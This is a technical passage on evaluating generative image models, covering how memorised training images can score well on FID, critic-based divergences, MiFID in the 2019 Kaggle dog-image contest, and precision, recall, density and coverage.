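(1 − 1/m²)(1 − 2/m²) … (1 − (m − 1)/m²) ≈ e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61

Gretton and colleagues print a bound of 0.63, which is slightly too high for large m, but the argument needs only a substantial probability.

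A batch without repeats consists of m separate outputs of the original model, just like a batch from running that model m times. The estimate from this batch has to be within ε of the original model's true score. It also has to be within ε of the list's true score, because the batch came from the list. The two true scores must then be close to each other:

|D(p, q) − D(p, q_list)| < 2ε

A longer list is even harder to detect. If it holds 10m² images, about 95% of batches contain no repeats.

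To apply this to memorisation, let q be the true distribution. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are samples from it and correspond to an m of about 224. If 224 generated images were enough to estimate a score accurately, the copying baseline would be within 2ε of a perfect score, and only a nearly perfect model could beat it. Gulrajani and colleagues conclude that a score can require generalisation only if estimating it takes a large sample relative to the training set. This is practical for GANs, which can generate 50 million images with a reasonable amount of computation.

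No sample of practical size can show that a model covers the whole true distribution, which might contain 10⁵⁰ different images. Gulrajani and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that no application that uses only samples could depend on such coverage.

### What the argument leaves open for FID

The argument does not explain why the copies beat the GAN on FID, because FID's bias is very large with only 224 images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* how many images the estimate needs in the worst case, assuming Gaussian features. With d features, the usual formula needs a number of images proportional to d², and d² is about 4.2 million for Inception-v3. Even the best possible method needs a number proportional to d.

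If the usual 50,000 images are enough to estimate FID accurately, the argument implies only that a model and a list of 50,000², or 2.5 billion, of its outputs would get nearly the same FID. CIFAR-10's training set is 50,000 times smaller than that list. Gulrajani and colleagues give their FID sample size as 50,000 images in one place and 10,000 in another, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.

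A batch of this size contains plenty of evidence of copying. Drawing 50,000 times with replacement from 50,000 training images gives about 25,000 repeated pairs on average. A score could use these repeats to detect copying, but in FID they only make the estimated mean and covariance less accurate. The batch is about as informative as 25,000 new photographs, and at that size FID's bias is only about 2 points, compared with the GAN's FID of 38.6.

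A large sample is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and Gulrajani and colleagues claim only that it is necessary. FID needs many images mostly because its estimate is biased, not because it is very sensitive to repeated images.

### A critic trained from scratch

The remedy that Gulrajani and colleagues studied is a neural network divergence. Instead of a fixed feature network, it uses a new network, the critic, trained for each evaluation to tell generated images from real ones. In its simplest form, the score is

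D(p, q) = max over f of [ average f(real) − average f(generated) ]

where f is the function that the critic computes. The critic gives each image a number, and training pushes the numbers up for real images and down for generated ones. The wider the gap it achieves, the easier the two kinds of image are to tell apart, so lower is better.

A GAN already contains a critic, but that critic trained alongside the generator and on the same training images. For the evaluation, researchers freeze the generator and train an independent critic on its outputs and a held-out set. Raffel's *GANs and Divergence Minimization* presents this as the counterpart of held-out likelihood for models that provide only samples. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) had already used an independent critic to detect overfitting, but it applied the critic to sets of images that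 the critic had not trained on. Gulrajani and colleagues train a new critic for every comparison, so that each score measures the same thing.

The critic is a small network. Its three convolutional layers scan an image for local patterns, and a final layer combines the results into one number. The critic trains for 100,000 steps with 256 generated images per step, or 25.6 million in total. A GAN generates a new image almost every time, but the copying baseline has only 50,000 images, so the critic trains on each about 512 times. It can learn to recognise individual training images and give them low numbers, which widens the gap and worsens the score. Inception-v3 cannot do this because it does not change during the evaluation.

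On CIFAR-10, with held-out images as the reference, this score reverses the ranking:

| Source of the images | Divergence from the held-out set (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 12.97 |
| Training set | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++ | 16.17 |
| Variational autoencoder | 18.11 |

PixelCNN++ generates an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder learns to compress images into short codes and to turn new codes into images. Of the three models, only the GAN outperforms memorisation. Its lead is unlikely to be random error, because when Gulrajani and colleagues repeated the measurement 50 times on one GAN, the standard deviation of the scores was only about 0.5% of their mean.

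The reference images must be held out from training. Measured against the training images, the GAN had a divergence of 12.8 and the copying baseline had one of 0.000169, since no critic can separate a set of images from itself.

On the shrunken ImageNet photographs, 1,024 memorised images were enough to outscore the GAN under FID, but even a million were not enough under the new score.

Gulrajani and colleagues also tracked a larger GAN as it trained on 50,000 of these photographs, training a new critic for each measurement. The divergence fell steadily against both training and held-out images, but ended clearly lower against the training images. So the GAN kept improving on unseen images while fitting its training images more closely, which neither curve alone would have shown.

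### The critic's size sets the limit

A critic can penalise memorisation only if it has the capacity to recognise the memorised images. Gulrajani and colleagues cut the number of channels in each layer of the critic to a quarter, which reduced its parameters from about a million to about 66,000. With this smaller critic, 32,768 memorised photographs were enough to beat the ImageNet GAN.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that roughly p/ε² samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, match the full distribution to within ε for every critic with p parameters. This holds because a network of limited size can compute only a limited number of meaningfully different functions. A copier with a list that long therefore scores within ε of perfect. Like the scores it replaces, the remedy can miss copying, but only when the list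 is longer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general difficulty: a small distance can mean that the model is good or that the critic is too weak to detect the difference.

An unlimited critic would give even a perfect model the worst possible score, because it could memorise every held-out image and separate it from everything else. It would correspond to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of log 2. Arora and colleagues show that the divergence between a Gaussian and any finite sample from it is already log 2. A useful critic has to be large enough to memorise the training set but not so large that it can fully memorise the held-out set, which is usually smaller.

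That compromise seems workable for CIFAR-10 but much harder for Stable Diffusion, which had more than two billion training images. Diffusion models also require much more computation. At 1,000 steps per image, 25.6 million images would take 25.6 billion passes through the network, although newer methods need far fewer steps.

### Objections to the new ranking

Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that their score may favour GANs. The critic trains with the same objective as the network inside a WGAN-GP, so the GAN was trained on something very close to the test. They cite experiments in which scores based on different GAN objectives largely agreed, but every model in those experiments was a GAN. Their comparison was also uneven because they trained 64 GANs with randomly chosen settings and reported the best, but only 10 models of each other type, all with their designers' settings. The GAN's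 lead over PixelCNN++ and the autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model. Its lead over the training set is more informative because the training set has no settings to tune, though choosing the best of 64 still helps the GAN a little.

A critic's score also depends on its design and training schedule, and potentially even on the software version, whereas two laboratories can compute FID with the same published network. Gulrajani and colleagues say that comparisons across studies would require everyone to use identical code. They offer their critic as a testbed for experiments, not as a new standard.

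If the held-out set is small, the critic can memorise it too, which makes every model look worse than it is. With 10,000 held-out images, the critic trains on each one about 2,560 times. To find out whether this bias changes rankings, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and scored them against held-out sets of 10,000 and 1.29 million images. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, so the small set ranked the GANs in nearly the same order as the large one. The test did not include a copying baseline, so it doesn't show whether the bias affects a GAN and a list of real photographs equally.

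### Noise can pass for diversity

In *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) dispute that the neural network divergence measures generalisation at all. They looked for the smallest part of a training set that a generator could memorise and still score as well as one that had memorised the whole set. One clearly classified image per class is enough for the Inception Score, and they argue that two images can suffice for a common version of precision and recall.

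The attack on the neural network divergence used a generator that picks a memorised MNIST digit and adds random noise to every pixel. The critic was a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. The number of memorised digits ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 (the whole training set), and the generator produced new noise throughout the critic's training.

Adding noise to the digits improved the score, although it made them look worse and so should have worsened it. At the highest noise level, where the digits were still recognisable, 1,000 memorised digits scored much better than all 60,000 without noise. The critic also gave the same score to noisy sets based on 10,000 and 60,000 digits. It could no longer memorise individual images, because it never received the same noisy version twice.

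This is a serious problem for the claim that memorisation cannot win, but Thanh-Tung and Tran tested only fully connected critics, whose architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional critic like the one Gulrajani and colleagues used might detect pixel noise more easily.

They propose generating a fixed set of images, such as 60,000, and training the critic only on that set. The critic is then trained on the same noisy images repeatedly and can learn them, and in their experiment more noise now gave a worse score. When they applied both procedures to real GANs trained on parts of MNIST, the scores differed only slightly. They infer that GANs add far less noise to their outputs than the artificial generator did, so ordinary models probably gain little from this loophole.

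However, the repaired measure cannot distinguish copying the whole training set from perfect generalisation. A perfect generator's batch of 60,000 digits is statistically equivalent to MNIST's training set, which is also 60,000 digits from the true distribution. A copier that outputs each training digit once would therefore get the same score, on average, as the perfect generator. The original procedure could distinguish the two because it let a generalising model keep producing new images. The repaired measure can still expose a model that memorised a small part of its training set.

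Thanh-Tung and Tran still found both versions of the neural network divergence more robust than the other scores they compared. They conclude that samples alone are not enough to measure generalisation and suggest also examining how abruptly a generator's output changes as its random input changes. The output should jump from one image to the next if the generator has stored images, and change more smoothly if it has learned the distribution. Their experiments with this idea are preliminary.

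### When memorisation is acceptable

All of these tests rest on the assumption that copying is a failure, but Gulrajani and colleagues concede that for many purposes it is not. A researcher might train a generative model to learn a useful internal description of images, or to work out the position of objects in three dimensions, and never need a new picture from it. Such a model does not have to outperform memorisation by being closer to the true distribution than its training set is. For these purposes, they write, "most of our arguments are irrelevant".

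## The Kaggle dog-image contest: what happened when FID earned prizes

In the summer of 2019 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, offered prizes for programs that generate realistic pictures of dogs. A good FID could win money, and some entrants passed off stored training images as the output of a new model. The organisers, who describe the results in *On Training Sample Memorization*, had expected copying to be a major problem. One of them, Colin Raffel, had also worked on the CIFAR-10 copying test.

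Entrants received 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Each entry was a program that had to train a model and generate 10,000 images of 64×64 pixels within nine hours on one graphics processor. The program had no internet access, so it could not download more photographs or a pretrained network. The organisers count 924 teams and 11,192 entries. Their earlier abstract, *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019), gives over 37,000 entries, which may include programs that never received a score. The top five teams won $2,000 each, and the top 100 received Kaggle medals.

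### How entrants copied

The organisers read the code of the 1,000 highest-ranked entries and recorded whether and how each one copied training images. Almost all the entries they removed were designed to memorise the training set. The crudest method was to submit the training photographs themselves.

The most elaborate method was the memorisation GAN, which has the same two networks as an ordinary GAN but trains them separately. The discriminator, which classifies images as real or fake, first trains only on the contest photographs until it recognises members of the training set. The entrant then freezes it and trains the generator against it. Instead of the usual random numbers, the generator receives a list of zeros with a single 1, and each position of the 1 ends up producing one training photograph.

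Other entrants didn't pretend to use a GAN and trained a network directly to output photograph number 57 when given the number 57. A third group fed the training photographs through autoencoders, which returned slightly degraded copies. A variational autoencoder can legitimately generate images from random codes, but these entrants cheated by using codes that came from training photographs. The remaining entries altered the photographs by cropping, warping, blending or adding noise instead of generating images.

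Entries that copied training images had the best FIDs on both the public leaderboard, which entrants could see during the contest, and the private one, which decided the prizes. Memorisation GANs were among the top performers, and participants argued for a long time over whether the rules allowed them. The organisers eventually banned them.

### MiFID

To discourage copying, the organisers ranked entries by the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance (MiFID), which multiplies FID by a penalty when the generated images are too close to the training images.

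The closeness measure is the memorisation distance, s. For each generated image, a program finds the most similar training image in the feature space and subtracts their cosine similarity from 1. Averaging over all generated images gives

s = average over generated images g of [ min over training images t of (1 − |cos(g, t)|) ]

A low value means that the generated images lie close to training images. The score is then

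MiFID = FID × 1/(s + ε) if s < τ

MiFID = FID otherwise

where τ is the threshold and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As with FID, lower is better.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and a batch has just three images, whose closest training images have similarities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92. The distances are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, so s is 0.05 and the multiplier is 20. The table compares such an entry with two others, using invented numbers:

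| Entry | FID | Memorisation distance | Multiplier | MiFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest GAN | 40 | 0.20 | 1 | 40 |
| GAN trained to memorise | 10 | 0.05 | 20 | 200 |
| Degraded copies | 15 | 0.16 | 1 | 15 |

The penalty works on the memorising GAN, but the degraded copies win because they are just far enough from their originals to avoid it. Partial copying can also avoid the penalty, because s is an average. If 30% of the images are exact copies and the rest have a distance of 0.22, s is 0.154 and no penalty applies. A penalised entry can still win if its FID is low enough. Copies with an FID of 5 and a distance of 0.14 would score about 36, ahead of the honest GAN.

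A later medical-image contest avoided this last problem by using separate cut-offs for FID and copying, so a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on the other. According to the *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (2024), the organisers also checked suspected copies by hand, looking for details such as tissue boundaries in exactly the same place.

### Choosing the threshold and the network

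The Kaggle organisers set the final threshold after entries closed, during two weeks reserved for rescoring. This let them adapt it to the entries they received. It also made the penalty harder to evade, since an entrant who knew the threshold could degrade the copies just enough to clear it.

For similar reasons, the organisers replaced Inception-v3 as the feature network for the private ranking with NASNet, another network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They also added dog pictures from private collections and the internet to the reference images, and kept both changes secret during the contest. The public score used Inception-v3 and the training photographs. Entrants had both, so they could compute that score themselves and tune their models to it.

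They chose NASNet because it seemed to separate copying entries from honest ones most cleanly. They labelled a subset of entries roughly and compared networks by what they called the memorisation margin:

margin = min over τ of Σ (s − τ)²

where the sum runs over the entries. As printed, this formula doesn't use the labels. The τ that minimises it is simply the average distance, so the margin measures how widely the distances are spread. A network that doubled every distance would get four times the margin without separating the two groups any better. NASNet's distances did cover about twice the range of Inception-v3's, so its larger margin is weak evidence that it was the better choice. In practice both networks worked fairly well, with honest and copying entries forming two distinct peaks.

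But some entries fell between the peaks, so no threshold could sort them all correctly. Entrants could appeal if the score had penalised an honest model. To find copies that had escaped the penalty, the organisers needed experts in generative models to read the code. MiFID cut this work to about a fifth, because the organisers could set the threshold to catch most cheats ranked below 100 and concentrate on the teams in line for medals and prizes.

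The organisers recommend MiFID for screening contest entries, not as a general replacement for FID. The widely used software library TorchMetrics now includes it as *Memorization-Informed Frechet Inception Distance (MiFID)*, with Inception-v3 features and a default threshold of 0.1. In the organisers' Inception-v3 histogram, distances run from about 0.10 to 0.24, so this default would probably have missed most of the copying entries shown there.

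The honest entries also changed rank when the network changed. Among the top 500, an entry's FID rank differed by an average of 94.7 places between the two leaderboards, and only one entry was in the top five on both. The organisers attribute this to the network, but the reference images had also changed, so the network may explain only part of the difference.

### Better FID, closer to the training set

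The organisers found a second problem among 500 legitimate entries, most of them versions of well-known GANs. Entries with a better FID tended to produce images closer to the training photographs. The correlation between FID and memorisation distance was 0.964 on one leaderboard and 0.955 on the other, where 1 would mean that all entries lie on a straight line.

The organisers think that models with better FID memorise more, even when nobody intends it. They concede that some correlation between FID and distance to the training images is expected, because a model that has learned the true distribution will produce images near them. But they found a high correlation even among the top 100 entries, where they say people can barely see differences in quality. They argue that a fair measure of quality should not depend on distance to the training set when entries are equally good.

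The appendix to *On Training Sample Memorization* weakens that argument, because it shows samples from ranks 1 to 100 and describes their quality as visibly declining with rank. The organisers also collected 50,000 human ratings of images from the top 100 teams. These could show whether the correlation persists among entries that people rate equally, but the organisers do not report this comparison.

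Experiments that count copies directly give better evidence that memorisation can improve FID in real models. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) varied the training settings of diffusion models and found that settings with more memorisation tended to give a lower FID. This doesn't establish that memorisation improved FID in the dog contest.

The correlation between FID and memorisation distance could also arise because better images lie closer to real ones. Suppose several generators produce new dog photographs, unrelated to the training set, and then blur them by different amounts. More blur worsens FID and moves the images away from every sharp photograph of a dog, including those in the training set. The two measures would be strongly correlated even though no generator had memorised anything. The contest entries differed widely in quality, with FIDs up to about 140, so this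 effect could easily account for much of the correlation. On each leaderboard, both measures also used the same feature network, so any quirk of that network could affect both.

The second-placed entrant's notes show how FID can improve a great deal without any attempt to copy the training images. *Generative Dog Images 2nd place solution (Japanese)* (yabea, 2019) describes adding parts of BigGAN, a large and successful GAN, to a simpler one, which brought the FID to about 37. Changing the layers lowered it to about 27, and also training the discriminator to classify the images lowered it to about 15. Two other techniques, which make training more stable, reduced the similarity to the training images. The better scores have ordinary explanations, although unintended memorisation is still possible.

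FID can improve with more copying or with none, depending on the amount of training data. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) describes diffusion models trained on sets of different sizes. With small sets, the models copied, and FID improved as the sets grew because more stored images cover more of the true distribution. When the sets were just large enough for copying to stop, the images were blurred and FID got worse. With still larger sets, the models produced new images and FID improved again.

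A follow-up by the contest paper's first author suggests that each reading holds over part of the range of distances from the training images. In *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) sorted BigGAN's pictures of horses by their distance to the nearest training image. Closer pictures looked better over the whole range, but within the closest fifth there was no visible difference in quality.

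Bai and colleagues then changed the training so that the generator did not learn from any output within a set distance of a training image. Up to a distance of 0.13, this made the outputs less similar to the training set with little effect on FID, so some of the original model's similarity to the training set was unnecessary for a good FID. Larger distances made FID worse, as one would expect if closeness also reflects quality.

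### What a comparison with held-out images could settle

The memorisation distance alone is not enough to tell which of the two readings is right, because it lacks a baseline, the distance from new photographs of dogs to their nearest training photographs. If all 500 honest entries were farther from the training photographs than new photographs are, the correlation could reflect only how realistic each model's dogs were.

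One way to check for memorisation is to test whether generated images lie closer to the training set than held-out photographs do. Bai and colleagues found that BigGAN's images did on CIFAR-10. Their held-out images came from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection whose makers had removed near-duplicates of training images. This makes the test stricter, because even fresh photographs from the true distribution would include some near-duplicates. The same models appeared to memorise less when CIFAR-10's ordinary test set was the baseline.

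Even with a fair held-out set, this check can mislead. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) gives an example in which the data are points from a ten-dimensional bell curve. The model never sees the training points, but the points it produces cluster more tightly around the centre than the real ones. This puts them closer to the training set than held-out points are, so a test based on this comparison reports strong copying. But they are just as close to the held-out points as to the training points. An image generator that makes only typical dogs could produce the same false alarm.

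A test for memorisation has to check whether generated images lie closer to the training photographs than to an equal number of held-out photographs. Suppose two entries both have an average distance of 0.20 to the nearest training photograph, and so receive the same penalty under MiFID. If the first is also 0.20 from the nearest held-out photograph, its images are close to dog photographs in general. If the second is 0.26 away, its images depend on the particular photographs it trained on. The second entry might still be overfitting without producing outright copies. Majhi and Bagchi detect such copies by counting only pairs of images that are nearly identical.

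One could calculate this gap for each of the 500 contest entries and see whether it grows as FID improves. If it does, the organisers are right that better-scoring models memorise more. If the gap stays near zero, the correlation comes from image quality.

Comparing a model's FID against the training set with its FID against a held-out set is not a reliable test for memorisation. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) tried this on models that had memorised their training images, and FID did not reveal it. The researchers did detect the memorisation when they searched for the input that best reproduced each image and compared the errors for training and unseen images.

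The two sets of photographs must also be a random split of one collection. The contest had no such split, because the organisers gave entrants all 20,579 photographs. The private ranking used extra pictures from other sources, so a generator's images could be farther from them simply because they are a different kind of dog photograph. For a proper comparison, the organisers would have had to hold back a random part of the original photographs before the contest began.

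## Precision and recall: a copy always lands next to a real image

Two image generators can have the same FID even if one produces unrealistic images and the other lacks variety. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two GANs trained on MNIST's handwritten digits that both had an FID of 49. One generated clean digits but only some of the ten, while the other generated all ten badly. A digit classifier's average confidence was 96.7% on the first GAN's images and 88.6% on the second's.

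It is also hard to predict which failure will worsen FID more. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) trained StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic portraits, on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. A version that made good but similar faces had almost the same FID as one whose faces were varied but practically all broken. They concluded that FID gives more weight to variety than to quality. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds this pattern for varied collections such as ImageNet, but finds that FID follows realism more closely for FFHQ. The two papers differ on FFHQ, so the balance probably depends on the models as well as the photographs.

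### The original definition

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed replacing the single value with two. Precision is how much of the model's output could have come from the real distribution, and recall is how much of the real distribution the model can produce. Let P be the real distribution and Q the model's. Then Q has precision α at recall β if the two share a common part μ:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

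Here ν_P is what the model misses and ν_Q is what it adds. If P contains the ten digits equally often and Q reproduces only five of them, perfectly, μ consists of those five digits, so α is 1 and β is 0.5. If Q contains all ten digits in the wrong proportions, the mismatch could lower either α or β, so the method gives a curve of possible pairs.

Taken literally, this definition would reveal the copying baseline. Its recall would be close to 0, because 50,000 stored photographs are a tiny share of all the photographs that could exist. But P is unknown, so Sajjadi and colleagues estimate the curve from samples. They sort the Inception features of real and generated images into 20 clusters and compare how much of each set falls into each cluster. A stored photograph therefore counts the same as a new one in the same cluster.

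In their own test of the method, copying even counts as the ideal. The reference set contained CIFAR-10 test images from five classes, and training images stood in for the generated ones. FID was similar whether the training images came from four classes or six, while the new curves showed whether a class was missing or extra. When the training images came from the same five classes, the correct result was high precision and high recall.

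### Balls around each image

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the clusters misjudge a model whose images are very alike, and replaced them with nearest neighbours. They take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and turn them into feature vectors with VGG-16, another network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Around each real vector they draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real vectors, usually with k = 3. They do the same for the generated vectors, using only generated neighbours. The balls are small where images are crowded and large where they are sparse. Then

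precision = (generated images inside at least one real ball) / (all generated images)

recall = (real images inside at least one generated ball) / (all real images)

Precision and recall can show problems that FID misses. For example, BigGAN's pictures of lemons and broccoli had a good FID but very low recall, because the model missed much of the variety in those classes.

The paper says recall approximates the share of the training set that the generator can reproduce. "Reproduce" here means generating images similar to the training images, but a generator that copies them exactly fits this description best.

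### Density and coverage

A real image unlike all the others has distant neighbours, so its ball is huge, and any generated image inside it counts as realistic. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues knew about these balls but expected few generated images to land in them. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found the problem more serious. They drew real and generated points from two bell curves in 64 dimensions, added one real outlier and moved the generated points towards it. Beyond a certain distance, precision rose even though the generated points were moving away from all the other real ones.

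Recall has the same problem with real and generated images swapped, because an unrealistic generated image gets a huge ball that may contain many real images. When Naeem and colleagues added StyleGAN's oddest outputs to its more typical ones, recall rose by more than 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms.

Their replacements use only the balls around real images:

density = (1/kM) × Σ over generated images g of (number of real balls that contain g)

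coverage = (real images whose ball contains at least one generated image) / (all real images)

where M is the number of generated images. For density, landing in an outlier's ball earns only 1/k, while an image in a crowded region lies in many balls and earns more. Density can therefore exceed 1. Coverage ignores the distances between generated images, so odd outputs can't inflate it in the same way. In the StyleGAN test it rose by less than 2%.

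### Six points in the plane

Suppose the feature network produces only two numbers per image, k is 2, and the training set has six images:

A (0, 0), B (2, 0), C (1, 2), D (4, 2), E (3, 4), F (10, 0)

The second-nearest neighbour of A is C, at a distance of √5, so the ball around A has a radius of about 2.24. The balls around B and C are the same size, and those around D and E have a radius of 2.83. The second-nearest neighbour of F, the outlier, is B, so the ball around F has a radius of 8. A point on the edge of a ball counts as inside.

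The table gives the scores of four generators, each of which outputs six images. The reference set is the training set.

| Generated images | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each training image | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Six points in the empty space near F | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| A, six times | 1 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A once and F five times | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

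The copying baseline is in the top row. Every copy is at distance zero from its original and therefore inside the original's ball, however small that ball is. This makes precision and coverage 1. Each original is likewise inside the ball around its copy, so recall is also 1. Density is higher still, because each ball contains a copy of its own centre as well as copies of the k neighbours. That gives (k + 1)/k, or 1.5 here, whereas a perfect model's expected density is 1. (A program that leaves out points exactly on the edge would give 1 for the copies too.)

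The second row shows the outlier problem. The points are (8, 5), (9, 4), (10, 3), (10, 6), (11, 4) and (12, 5), and each is at least 3 away from every real image. Precision is still perfect, because all six are inside the ball around F. Density and coverage are much lower.

The generator in the third row has memorised a single image. It scores poorly only on recall and coverage, the two measures of variety, and a generator that kept repeating one new, realistic image would also score poorly on them.

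The last row is based on a worst case that Thanh-Tung and Tran constructed from the two training images farthest apart. The single copy of A has F as its nearest generated neighbour, so its ball has a radius of 10 and contains the entire training set. Two stored images thus get perfect precision and recall. This works in a batch of any size if one of the two images appears at most k times. A generator is unlikely to do this by accident, and coverage is harder to inflate.

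### Held-out points

Now replace the reference set with six held-out images from the same source:

(0.5, 1), (2.5, 1), (1.5, 3), (4.5, 3), (3.5, 5), (5.5, 1)

If we draw new balls around these points and score the six training images again, precision is 0.83, and recall, density and coverage are all 1. Precision is below 1 only because F, a real image, is outside every ball. A new photograph that was just as unusual would also have been outside them.

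As with FID, the copying baseline does about as well against held-out images as new real images would on average.

Naeem and colleagues prove what that average is. Pick one reference image and rank all the other images, real and generated, by their distance from it. If they all come from the same distribution, every order is equally likely. The chosen image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real. With equally many real and generated images, each of those neighbours is real with a probability of about ½, so

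expected coverage ≈ 1 − 1/2ᵏ

For k = 5, the value they recommend, this is 0.969. The expected density is exactly 1.

They meant this as a check that a perfect generator gets a good score, but the proof requires only that the generated images are independent draws from the true distribution, and training images meet that condition. A batch of 10,000 different CIFAR-10 training images should therefore have a coverage of about 0.969 against the 10,000 test images. If the copying baseline draws its 10,000 images at random with repeats allowed, the batch contains about 9,060 different images and the expected coverage falls only to 0.960.

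The same reasoning shows what happens to a generator that has memorised only a small part of its training set. With N held-out images and n different images in the batch,

expected coverage ≈ 1 − (N/(N + n))ᵏ

With N = 10,000 and k = 5, coverage is about 0.38 for 1,000 stored images and 0.87 for 5,000. Precision and density stay the same on average. Like FID, these metrics penalise only missing variety.

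The four scores, like FID, have no term for novelty, because each compares only two sets of images. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows how closely related such scores are by deriving nearest-neighbour precision and recall, coverage and two later variants as extreme points of curves that compare two distributions.

### Fourteen sanity checks

Copying is far from the only problem with these scores. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores, including precision and recall as well as density and coverage. They collected 14 simple checks, mostly from earlier papers, that use artificial data with a known right answer:

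- Five compare two bell curves that differ in their average, their width or a single dimension. One of these adds an outlier, and another changes the units of one dimension.
- Three use data with several clusters. The generator drops some of them, invents extra ones or smears two together.
- Two vary the number of points, using partly overlapping cubes.
- Two use curved shapes, such as a sphere surrounded by a ring that never touches it.
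- Two imitate features of data tables, such as whole numbers and a few extremely large values.

Most checks test both whether a score moves in the right direction and whether it gets close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases. Altogether there are 30 criteria, and the published results give these totals:

| Score | Criteria passed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Precision | 11 |
| Recall | 9 |
| Density | 18 |
| Coverage | 13 |

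Density did best of the twelve scores, and none of the other eight passed more than 13. All twelve failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, and none gave consistent values once there were more than 1,000 points. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can establish that a model is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

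Räisä and colleagues argue that a score that fails on simple data, such as bell curves and cubes, is unlikely to work on more complicated data, such as real images. The argument is reasonable for failures such as the outlier problem, which also appears with StyleGAN's images, but less so for failures on the checks designed for data tables.

None of the 14 checks tests for copying. Each compares a real distribution with a generated one, and none involves a training set that a generator could copy. Räisä and colleagues left copying out deliberately because they think it is enough for a score to measure one quality well. A score could therefore pass every check and still miss memorisation completely.

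### Clipped density and coverage

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, respond directly to this criticism. They point out that density can hide bad images, because a generated image that lies in many balls earns more than 1 and makes up for another that earns nothing. They cap each image's contribution at 1:

clipped density (before scaling) = average over generated images g of min( (real balls that contain g)/k, 1 )

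They also shrink every ball larger than the median to the median radius. In the six-point example, this reduces the radius of the ball around F from 8 to about 2.5, so the six points near it score 0 instead of 0.5. To set the scale, they divide the score by the one that the real images get when each is compared with the others, and cap the result at 1.

Clipped coverage counts how many generated images are in each real ball, instead of checking only whether there is one:

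clipped coverage (before scaling) = average over real images r of min( (generated images in the ball around r)/k, 1 )

A correction then makes the score fall linearly as bad images replace good ones. A score of 0.7 on either measure means the batch is equivalent to one with 70% good images and 30% bad ones.

Salvy and colleagues report that both scores perform well on Räisä and colleagues' checks. They also ran their own tests, mostly on CIFAR-10, in which they replaced photographs with noise, removed classes or added outliers to both sets. Only the two clipped scores behaved as intended in every test. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, since the same researchers designed the scores and chose the tests, which they acknowledge may miss some cases.

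In the CIFAR-10 tests, a random half of the photographs stood in for a perfect generator and was scored against the other half. The scaling is designed to give such a batch a score of about 1. The best trained generators reached only about 0.4, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as substantial room for improvement. But a program that output a stored copy of the first half would also score about 1, far above the best trained models. Salvy and colleagues list memorisation among the qualities their scores do not measure, and they refer readers to separate tests for it.

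### What good precision and recall can show

Marion and Wu write that precision and recall "partially address" the difficulty of telling generalisation from memorisation, though without formal guarantees. They used neither score in their own memorisation experiments. The scores can detect some failures. A generator of random noise should have low precision, and one that has memorised a handful of images has low recall. But a model that has memorised a large training set scores well on both, so the scores don't distinguish it from a model that generalises.

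Researchers could learn more from precision by computing it twice, against the training set and against an equally large held-out set. In Naeem and colleagues' 64-dimensional test without outliers, generated points drawn from the same distribution as the reference set had a precision of only 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, whereas an exact copy of the reference set scores 1 on both. A copying model's precision would therefore drop sharply when the held-out set replaced the training set, while a model that generalises would score about the same against either. Density and coverage are better calibrated, at 1.06 and 0.97 for the same generated points, so they leave less room for a gap that would distinguish copies from new images.

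However, researchers usually report precision and recall against a single reference set and treat higher values as better. *ROMS-IMLE* (Vashist and Li, 2026) presents a generator that makes an image in a single step. On CIFAR-10 it has an FID of 3.93, a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.80. The best precision and recall among the models they compare it with are 0.70 and 0.60. Vashist and Li reasonably interpret strong precision and recall, together with a competitive FID, as evidence that the images are realistic and diverse, but the copying baseline would have a better FID and could reach 1 on both precision and recall.

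Copying is a particular concern with Vashist and Li's training method, which finds the most similar generated image for each training image and adjusts the generator to bring the two closer together. This should raise recall whether the generator learns the distribution or stores the images. They check for copying separately by showing generated faces beside the eight most similar training photographs, as measured by CLIP, and the generated faces visibly differ from the photographs. The check covers a collection of celebrity portraits but not CIFAR-10, where the model's lead in both precision and recall is large.

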